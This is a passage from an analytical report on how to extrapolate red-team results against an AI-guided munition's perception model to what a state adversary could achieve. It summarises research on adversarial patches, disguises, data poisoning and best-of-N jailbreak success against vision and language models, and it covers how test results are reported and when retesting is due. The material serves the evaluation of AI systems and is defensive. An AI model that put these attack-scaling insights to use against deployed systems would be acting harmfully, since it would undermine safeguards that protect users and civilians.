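where *f*₁ is the number of kinds the team has seen exactly once and *n* is the number of successes of all kinds. Suppose software generates disguises for the munition at random and 20 of them work. Thirteen are of one kind, two other kinds appear twice each, and three kinds appear once each. The chance that the next success is new is then about 3/20, or 15%.

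Ecologists also use such counts to estimate how many species they have missed. A common formula adds *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) to the number already seen, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here it adds 9/4, for a total of about 8 kinds, which matches the saturating curve. But the formula gives a minimum, and it covers only what this software could find.

The Good–Turing estimate suits fuzzing because fuzzing produces very large samples. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n*. With a million inputs, the typical error would be at most 0.1 percentage points, but with 20 successes it could be as much as 22 points, which is more than the estimate.

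A worse problem is that the formula assumes each success is an independent draw from an unchanging process, which isn't how people work. Once a net has fooled the munition, a sensible team stops using nets and tries something else. It may then see each of its six successful attacks only once, and the formula would give 6/6, or a 100% chance that the next success is new. That figure would come almost entirely from how the team chose its attacks, so it would be of little use for judging the munition. The estimate is therefore best used for the parts of a campaign that software runs with little steering.

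*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extend the estimate to a larger number of test inputs, but the extra inputs must come from the same source. If a campaign produces no successful attacks, there are no data to fit the curves to, and Good–Turing can at most put an upper limit on the chance that the next input of the same sort would succeed.

A second red team would provide a different kind of evidence. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. For two red teams, the estimate is

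total ≈ first team's attacks × second team's attacks / attacks that both found.

If two teams each find six attacks, the estimated total is about nine when they have four in common and about 36 when they have only one in common. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently, so it will be too low if both have read the same papers.

### What experiments have found

If attacks on image-recognition models usually followed one kind of curve as the attacker's effort increased, a tester could use it to extrapolate from weeks of red teaming to years of state effort. Recent experiments help a little, but none tested a weapon, and most increased the attacker's effort far less than 650-fold.

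Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 vision models with a 10-step computer search and then with a 200-step search that used about 19 times as much computing. They ran both searches on 994 photographs and, of those a model normally labelled correctly, measured the share it still labelled correctly under attack. One model's score fell from 60.1% under the shorter search to 8.4% under the longer one, while another's fell by only 2 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 models lost at least 20 points.

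A model's score in the short test did not predict how much it would lose in the long one. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Huang and colleagues found that a much better predictor, taken from the records of the same short test, was how much further the attack got than it had with a single step. This measure had a correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. If a tester could run the long test on only 11 models and used this measure to choose them, all 11 would have been among the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by short-test score would have found five, about as many as choosing at random.

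The attacks were also still causing new failures after 200 steps. Huang and colleagues continued to 500 steps on five of the models. In the most fragile group, about 28% of the pictures that had survived 200 steps then failed. But four models whose developers had hardened them against attack had no further failures between 10 and 200 steps. The saturating curve may therefore be roughly right for some models and badly wrong for others.

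These attackers had full access to each model and made slight changes to one digital picture at a time. A disguise for a launcher has to work after printing, in different weather and from many angles, so a longer search might help less than it did in the digital attacks. Or it could help more, because a team learns to print better as it goes.

Object detectors are closer to the munition's perception model, because they must locate objects as well as label them. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, counted the queries needed to suppress the main detection in an image. On one detector, changing a single search setting cut the median from 1,079 queries to 529, while the success rate stayed at about 78%. The paper also gives a median of 49 for the same detector, so the comparison between settings is more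 reliable than the absolute numbers. If one setting can halve the number of queries, a team-week of a state's work may not be equivalent to a team-week of the red team's.

As the team allowed larger patches, its success rate against two of the three detectors levelled off, at about 60% for one and 86% for the other. These limits may come from the team's search method rather than from the detectors.

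An attacker without the target model, such as a state that had never recovered a munition, has to practise on substitute models. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that each doubling of the number of substitutes, from 1 to 64, raised the success rate against image classifiers by about the same number of percentage points. This trend must eventually fail, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. It also depended on the technique used. With common techniques, adding more substitutes eventually made the search for an attack stall. Some of the researchers work at RealAI, the Chinese company that sells software for testing models against attack.

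The curve also depends on how robust the target is. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that handle both pictures and text, with and without an added instruction to ignore misleading text in the picture. The attack broke the least robust model within 300 steps despite the instruction, and the steps after the first 100 helped considerably. The most robust model, given the same instruction, was almost as hard to attack after 300 steps as after 100.

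The best direct test of extrapolation comes from language models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the results of 100 attempts at each harmful request to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000. Their formula is

share unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n* / *N*)^*α*,

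where *α* comes from how much the requests differ in difficulty. If 30% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and *α* were 0.3 (both invented), about 15% would be unbroken after 1,000. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04.

So a tenfold extrapolation can work well. But each attempt repeated the same method on the same set of requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers could change with a different set. They also found that one attack method did better than another on the first attempt but worse by the fifteenth. Nobody in these experiments checked a 650-fold extrapolation, which goes nearly three times as far as a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale.

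It is also uncertain how many attempts a state's budget would buy. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate against language models. For one model, the amount differed more than tenfold between attack methods. The measurements stopped at ten queries, so they can't show what years of work would achieve.

### Why a state is more than a longer red team

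Every curve above models the state as the same eight people working for 1,950 weeks. A real state would change its methods. Its spies might steal the training data while its engineers took apart a recovered munition, and a curve fitted to three weeks of testing disguises can't predict what either group would find. If the state had five separate methods and each levelled off at eight attacks, it would have 40 attacks in total, even though the saturating curve correctly described each method. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) makes the related point that a model may pass a test that uses a weak attack and still be easy to fool with a more advanced one.

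A state's people also learn as they work. Suppose the state spreads its 1,950 team-weeks evenly over three years, and its people become twice as productive each year. Its effort would then equal 650 + 1,300 + 2,600, or 4,550, of the red team's team-weeks. The logarithmic estimate would rise only from 24 attacks to 26, but the power-law estimate would rise from 357 to about 610. Progress could also be much less smooth than any of these curves. A laboratory might achieve nothing for two years, then recover a working munition and find most of its attacks in the following months.

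Finally, a state can concentrate on the one failure it needs. NIST notes that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. A red team that wants to list many weaknesses may move on from a promising disguise after a week, while a state could spend years improving it.

During the munition's eight-week campaign, the best computed disguise improved from a 10% success rate after 5 person-weeks to 30% after 14. A logarithmic curve comes within about one percentage point of every logged figure and reaches the goal of 54% after 48 person-weeks. In theory, a state's 100 people could do that much work in less than three days. But a curve that levels off at 36% fits just as well, and if that curve is right, the state would never reach the goal.

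### Rating attackers and attacks

Some methods sort attackers into levels instead of using curves. RAND's scale, for example, puts the state about two levels above the red team. If each level can do everything the level below can, the state could also find any attack the red team found. This sets a minimum for what the state can do, though the inference can fail if the red team relied on files that the state could not get. The scale has no formula for how many more attacks the state would find.

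A more detailed system comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points to what an attack requires:

attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment.

More points mean a harder attack. The table below applies the system to two invented attacks on the munition.

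| Factor | Camouflage net | State's computed disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out | Up to one week: 1 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Access to the product | None needed: 0 | One munition for many months: 0 or 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 4 | 38 or 48 |

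The access score for the computed disguise is debatable, because the methodology gives 10 points for needing access for a month or more but none if the attacker can use the product without risk of detection, as a state could in its own laboratory.

A total below 10 is rated "basic", and a total of 25 or more is "beyond high". A product can meet even the strictest level of the vulnerability assessment with known weaknesses, as long as they are all rated beyond high. That may be reasonable for a bank card, but the top band has no upper limit, so it includes the attackers a weapon's buyer is worried about.

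The time scale also stops too early to distinguish an attack that takes seven months from one that takes three years, since both score 19. A staff of 100 gets no more points than a handful of experts. The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published a version for secure hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), so the approach is still in use. A version for perception models would need a longer time scale and a way to score staff size.

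The points work best for comparing attacks already identified and can't show how many others exist. The methodology includes one example in which extrapolation is sound, a numeric passcode with 5,026 possible values and a limit of 60 guesses an hour. An attacker would need about 42 hours on average to guess it. That calculation works because the number of codes is known and each guess takes the same time, but nobody has a complete list of the disguises that might fool the munition.

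### Estimating the time to compromise

Time-to-compromise models turn the question around and estimate how long an attacker would need. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, built one at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Its estimate depends on the attacker's skill and on the known vulnerabilities that the attacker can see, and it combines three processes by which an attacker might succeed. A simple model of this general type is

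*T* = *p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂ + *p*₃*t*₃,

where each *p* is the probability that the attacker has to use a particular route and each *t* is the time that route takes.

For the munition, suppose there is a 50% chance that an existing disguise works after a week's preparation, a 30% chance that the enemy has to adapt one for 10 weeks, and a 20% chance that it has to invent one over 100 weeks. The expected time is 0.5 + 3 + 20, or 23.5 weeks. If inventing a disguise took 300 weeks instead, the expected time would be 63.5 weeks. Most of the estimate comes from the time needed to invent a disguise, which nobody has measured. The average also doesn't show that the enemy has a 50% chance of succeeding after one week.

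*The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) finds several mathematical and methodological flaws in the original model and proposes a replacement that treats skill as a continuous quantity and uses details of each vulnerability. The replacement gave more realistic predictions with data from a national computer emergency team's vulnerability database. There is no comparable public database of attacks on military perception models, so the munition's testers would have to guess many of the inputs.

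The models are more useful for comparing designs. A follow-up paper, *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006), draws the stages of an attack as a graph and labels each link with the time attackers of different skill levels are expected to need. It uses the graph to measure how much a change to an industrial control system reduced the risk.

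The munition's planners could do the same with invented numbers. The enemy could recover a munition (12 months), read its memory (6 months) and design a disguise (8 months), taking 26 months in all. Or it could steal the contractor's files (20 months) and use them to design a disguise (4 months), taking 24. Encrypting the memory might add 12 months to the first route, but the enemy could still succeed in 24 months by stealing the files. Making the theft take 12 months longer instead would raise the fastest time only to 26 months. Doing both would raise it to 36. Even if all these times were 50% too long, encryption alone would still be a poor use of money.

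### Asking experts

When data are this scarce, an estimate will rest partly on opinion, and structured expert judgement makes that opinion easier to check. Each expert gives an estimate separately and explains it. The organisers then combine the answers, for instance as

*P* = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + *w*₃*P*₃,

where each *P* is one expert's probability and the weights *w* add to 1. In a version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the weights depend on how well the experts do on test questions whose answers the organisers already know.

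Suppose three experts put the chance that the state defeats the munition within three years at 20%, 50% and 80%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 50%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, based on the experts' answers to the test questions, it would be 41%.

The method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real question. Good test questions might come from six-month red-team campaigns. The organisers would show the experts the first three weeks of a campaign's log and ask what the team had found by the end. But there are few such campaigns on AI-enabled weapons, and no one can easily check a forecast about a foreign laboratory's secret work. Experts with the same background may also make the same mistake, and weighting their answers won't remove it.

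Experts could instead judge how plausible each curve is, but using their judgments to average the forecasts can mislead. If they gave the saturating curve a weight of 50%, the logarithmic curve 30% and the power law 20%, the average forecast would be just over 80 attacks. None of the curves predicts anything close to that, and most of the average comes from the power law, which the experts trusted least. It would be better to keep the three forecasts separate and give each one's weight alongside it.

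### What a wide range is good for

A forecast of anywhere from 8 to 357 attacks can help a program manager choose between designs and decide where to spend more on testing, if its assumptions are clear. The range is too wide to show whether the munition will survive a war.

Suppose a competing munition also has three known attacks after week 1 but only four after week 3. The saturating curve predicts that the state will find 4 attacks, the logarithmic curve 10 and the power law 22. The competitor has fewer predicted attacks than the example munition on every curve, so the manager can prefer it without knowing which curve is right. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* proposes its own measure for this kind of comparison between security designs.

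The ranking holds only if both munitions follow the same kind of curve. If the example munition's total levelled off and the competitor's followed the power law, the state would find 8 attacks on the first and 22 on the second. This is a serious concern because some of Huang and colleagues' models collapsed under a longer attack while others hardly changed. A ranking from a short test is more trustworthy if the attacks on both designs had stopped improving by the end.

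Extra weeks of testing would probably be more useful on the example munition, whose forecasts run from 8 to 357, than on the competitor, whose forecasts run from 4 to 22. Three more weeks would achieve little, because the curves predict 7, 8 and 9 attacks at week 6, and luck alone could account for a difference that small. At week 26 they predict 8, 12 and 23, so a six-month campaign could give good evidence for or against the power law, though it might not distinguish the other two curves. If the program can't run a six-month campaign, a second team working separately for three weeks would at least show how many of the first team's attacks other people find.

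## Reporting the result and deciding when to test again

The official who decides whether to buy the example munition may read only a one-page summary of the red team's campaign. That page should include both the strength of the attack and its result.

The page below is invented. It reports the earlier campaign, in which five people worked for eight weeks. Nets defeated version 3 of the perception model, so the contractor retrained it on pictures of launchers under nets. The test agency then tried the nets again on the retrained model, version 4.

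| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to start full production with version 4 of the perception model |
| Threat assessment | VOLT report, 2028 update. Test held in 2029. |
| Adversaries imitated | Launcher crews with nets. A state laboratory with one recovered munition. An intelligence service that influences some training pictures. |
| Access level | Black-box for nets. Gray-box for the computed disguise and poisoning. White-box at the end of the free attack. |
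| Effort | 40 person-weeks, of which 14 went on the computed disguise, plus 2 for the retest |
| Found and fixed | Nets fooled version 3 on 40% of launchers. With nets on half the launchers, it failed on 21% overall, above the 15% limit. Version 4 fails on 11%, or 14% if the real net is as good as analysts think possible (likely range 12% to 16%). |
| Found, not fixed | With the model's parameters, the team made a disguise that worked in 61 of 100 views. On 30 launchers, it would raise the overall failure rate to 17%. Nobody has tried it on version 4. |
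| Tried without success | Without the parameters, the best computed disguise worked 30% of the time (goal: 54%) and was still improving. Poisoning made the model fail on 6% of marked launchers (goal: 15%). Three days of trying to make the munition strike a bus. |
| Left out | Snow, dazzling lasers against the whole munition, jamming combined with disguise, disguises forecast for 2040 |
| What a state could do | With 15,600 person-weeks and 30 computed disguises, make version 3 fail on between 10.5% and 26.5% of launchers |
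| Assumption that moves this most | Whether disguises keep improving with effort. The low figure assumes that they level off at a 36% success rate, and the high one that they eventually always work. |
| Expires | When the model or a sensor changes, when the enemy has nets for more than 65 launchers, when a relevant new attack method or a much cheaper one appears, or after 12 months |

The 15% limit falls inside the extrapolated range, so the buyer can't tell from the range alone whether a state would defeat the munition. The low figure assumes that disguises never work more than 36% of the time, but the unfixed disguise worked 61% of the time once the team had the parameters. That makes the low figure hard to believe unless the state never gets the contractor's files.

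### What the official reporting table leaves out

A table in Appendix 4A of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) lists the minimum information that a survivability report must include. For every cyberattack activity, successful or not, testers must report the time on keyboard, the tool and the result, and for each success they must also report the root cause. They must also report every "white card", which is a declaration by the people running a test that something, such as the theft of a password, has happened when no one has done it. Giving the red team the model's parameters is much like playing a white card, so testers who treated the computed disguise as a cyberattack would have to disclose that the red team was given them.

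Heat-hiding nets fit a different part of the table, lethality, where testers must assess how far an adversary can reduce a weapon's effect through "signature management" and other means. But this part has no line for effort. A test agency could satisfy the table by reporting the hours its hackers spent on the munition's data link, without reporting how long anyone spent on the nets that defeated the munition.

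The table also has no line for the date of the threat assessment, the extrapolation to a stronger adversary, or the events that would make the result expire. Testers must record departures from the approved plan, but that requirement doesn't cover threats the planners never included.

Other documents fill some of these gaps. The same manual requires the test plan to describe the threats the team will portray and state whether anyone has validated them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires reports to cover the test's limitations, where testers could list the threats they left out. With some effort, a reader could reconstruct much of the munition's page from these documents, but not the extrapolated range, because none of the requirements calls for an estimate of it. The table sets only a minimum, so the test agency can add the missing lines.

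### The same result, badly reported

Someone in a hurry might shorten the page to this:

> The munition withstood a validated peer-state threat in an eight-week red-team campaign. The team attacked it more than 9,000 times and found one vulnerability, which the contractor has fixed. No further counter-AI testing is required.

The word "withstood" is wrong for version 3, which failed on too many launchers under nets. It is too early to use it for version 4, because that version has been tested only against nets.

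The team imitated a peer state, but the phrase "a peer-state threat" overstates the team's effort. The team had roughly the access of a state laboratory with one recovered munition, but it worked for 40 person-weeks, while a state might work for 15,600. An accurate sentence would be "A five-person team did not reach its goal for the computed disguise in 14 person-weeks."

The 9,000 attacks were designs that the team tried on its own copy of the model. The team tried only 12 printed designs on the real munition during the gray-box work.

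"One vulnerability" omits the disguise made with the parameters, perhaps because the writer thought no enemy would ever have them. Counterintelligence staff need to assess whether an enemy might get them, and the buyer should know that this question is still open. "Fixed" sounds more certain than the retest justifies, since version 4 might still exceed its limit against the best net that analysts consider possible.

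The statement "The threat was validated" is partly true. DIA or the military service validated the VOLT report, and engineers validated the nets, but nobody validated the team's skill, and the VOLT report did not include the poisoning attack. The statement also omits the date, so a reader in 2032 might mistake the 2028 enemy for a current one.

"No further testing is required" is the most harmful error, because it could still be in the file when the contractor issues version 9.

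### Judging another team's report

A reviewer who did not see the test can often detect its faults from what the report omits.

| Possible fault | Sign in the report |
|---|---|
| The threat assessment was out of date. | The word "validated" appears without a date. |
| The team tested a different model from the one on sale. | The report names the weapon but not the model version, or the last change to the model came after the last attack. |
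| The team spent little time on the AI. | The report gives calendar weeks but no hours for each attack. |
| Practice runs inflated the number of attempts. | There is one large total, with no division between the copy and the real weapon. |
| The attacks were too weak to fool anything. | The team never tried them on a model it already knew to be vulnerable. |
| The team ran out of time while still making progress. | The report gives only the final success rate. |
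| The repair may not work. | A weakness is "fixed", but there are no retest figures, or the retest used the contractor's own training pictures. |
| The planners left out important threats. | The limitations cover only weather and range time. |
| The extrapolation is overconfident. | It is a single number, or a range without the assumption behind it. |

None of these signs proves a fault, because the team may have done the work and forgotten to report it. The reviewer should ask for the log before rejecting the result. If the log contains no trial against a vulnerable model, the team can still run one with little effort. If the team's disguises can't fool an old model with known weaknesses, their failure against a new model is very weak evidence that the new model is robust.

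The watchdog group POGO has archived DOT&E's older annual reports and oversight lists, so reviewers outside the government can still study them. According to Terrill, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected when the office removed the reports from its website, arguing that publishing annual findings helps ensure critical deficiencies get fixed.

### When a result expires

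If a red team fools a weapon, the buyer should assume that the weakness remains until a retest shows otherwise. The result of a failed attack goes out of date much sooner, because a change to the weapon or to the enemy can make it irrelevant, but not every change requires a new test campaign.

A new threat assessment may require only recalculating the failure rate, unless it describes a new kind of net. Suppose a new VOLT report estimates that the enemy has nets for 90 launchers instead of 60. If the nets still work 20% of the time against version 4, the munition's overall failure rate rises from 11% to 15.5%, and it no longer meets its requirement. The page sets a lower threshold of 65 launchers because it allows for the better net, which works 26% of the time.

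**A retrained model** makes every measured success rate out of date, so the testers should start by trying the old disguises on it.

**A changed sensor** can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. If the contractor switches to a cheaper infrared sensor, a net may hide a launcher better or worse than before. The change would affect the poisoning result less, because that attack works through the training pictures. The Department of Defense requires programs to report major manufacturing changes that may affect performance, but a program office might not consider a substitute part major.

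**A new public attack method** is a reason to test again if it solves a problem that stopped the red team. Eight of the printed designs tested against the munition were too weak from most angles. If researchers published a way to make patterns work from every angle, the team's 14 person-weeks of failed attempts would be much weaker evidence that the munition is safe. The team could apply the new method to its stored designs without repeating the whole campaign.

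**A sharp fall in the cost of an attack** is easy to overlook because it changes neither the weapon nor the attack. The 30% disguise seemed harmless because the enemy could afford it for only 30 launchers, which gave version 3 an overall failure rate of 9%. If cheaper printing let the enemy disguise 90 launchers, that rate would rise to 23%, enough to defeat the munition even though the disguise missed its goal in the test.

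The 12-month limit is a precaution against changes that nobody noticed. The choice of 12 months is arbitrary, and a program whose enemy is changing quickly should choose a shorter limit.

### How often retesting is feasible

If the contractor issues a new model every month and the intelligence center updates the VOLT report every two years, the program would use the same description of the enemy for 24 versions of the model. A full campaign for each version would take 480 person-weeks a year, or about ten people working full time on a single weapon. Each campaign lasts eight weeks, so the contractor would issue the next version before the team finished testing the current one.

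The team could save labor by matching the size of each test to the size of the change. Each month, software could run the new model on recordings of every disguise the team has tried, which might take half a person-week. Every three months, the team could spend two person-weeks hanging nets over real vehicles. Once a year, the team could run a full campaign. This adds up to 54 person-weeks a year instead of 480.

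The monthly check would catch old weaknesses that had returned but would be poor at finding new ones. It would also become useless if the contractor obtained the recordings and trained the model on them, so the test agency should withhold some of them from the contractor.

The program could also put fewer versions into service. The contractor might retrain the model every month but update the munitions only twice a year, after a larger test. However, a known weakness would then stay in service longer.

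The Pentagon's new AI strategy calls for deploying AI vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. That target may not apply to a perception model built for one munition. Where it does apply, it leaves no time for an eight-week campaign before deployment.

### What policy requires after fielding

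Current policy requires testing to continue after a weapon enters service but sets no fixed interval. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires tests of AI-enabled systems to keep pace with model development. Program managers must set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and test plans must state how often models are trained and what retesting follows. The parent instruction recommends clear, quantifiable triggers, such as the passage of time. The munition's threshold of 65 launchers would be another good example of such a trigger.

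The instruction also calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems, but lists the urgent and middle tier routes as notable exceptions. The survivability manual has a similar weakness. For each acquisition decision, programs must repeat regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. But whether they must repeat adversarial tests depends on the acquisition route. Some programs could therefore keep running regression tests without ever repeating a red-team test.

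The 2024 rules may not apply to older weapons at all. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the rules are not retroactive and apply to new programs and to those that update their test master plans. The same page suggests that DOT&E may keep AI-enabled programs under oversight until their process for testing updates has been shown to work. That was a sensible idea, but the office has since removed 90 programs from its oversight list.

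The Pentagon may also lack the staff to follow its own rules. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported GAO's finding that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The AI testing manual relies on the office's toolkit, though the office does not run red teams itself. More directly, Military Times reported that staff cuts had led to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability.

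### What the buyer can do

The buyer can fix the weapon, restrict its use, monitor the threat, delay the purchase or accept the risk. Most decisions will combine several of these.

Fixing a weakness makes sense when the contractor understands its cause and the testers can check the repair. Retraining against nets, for example, halved the nets' success rate. Fixing is less attractive when each repair stops only one printed pattern and the team quickly finds another, because a state could do the same. A third kind of sensor may then be worth its cost.

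Restricting use works if a commander can recognise the dangerous conditions before releasing the weapon. If the munition does badly in snow, the air force can avoid using it there. If an attack makes it strike buses, commanders could forbid its use near roads with civilian traffic. But a restriction does little against a disguise that nobody can see from the aircraft.

Monitoring makes sense when an attack depends on something the enemy doesn't have yet and the intelligence agencies would probably notice it getting. An attack that needs a recovered munition meets these conditions better than one that needs stolen model files. Monitoring also requires a response that is ready in time, such as a retrained model. The AI testing manual requires test organisations to support returning to an earlier version if a new one performs badly, but for the munition, going back to version 3 would also bring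 back that version's weakness to nets.

The weapon can provide some warning. In March 2026, DOT&E promised to work with industry to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems. A munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it would have to transmit its last pictures beforehand.

Delay is most useful when a short test could change the decision. Nobody has tried the 61% disguise on version 4, and doing so might take two person-weeks. The buyer should wait for that result before starting full production. Low-rate production could go ahead in the meantime, because the Department of Defense allows it even for its largest programs before DOT&E submits its report on the initial operational test. A long delay is harder to justify if the munition would replace something worse and a war seems close.

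Accepting the risk is reasonable if the weapon meets its requirement even at the high end of the extrapolated range, or if every alternative is worse. A munition that misses a quarter of disguised launchers may still be far better than one that can't find launchers. The case for accepting the risk is much weaker when the weapon might strike a bus, because the people on the bus bear a risk that someone else accepted. Whoever accepts the risk should sign the page that lists it and set a date to review it.
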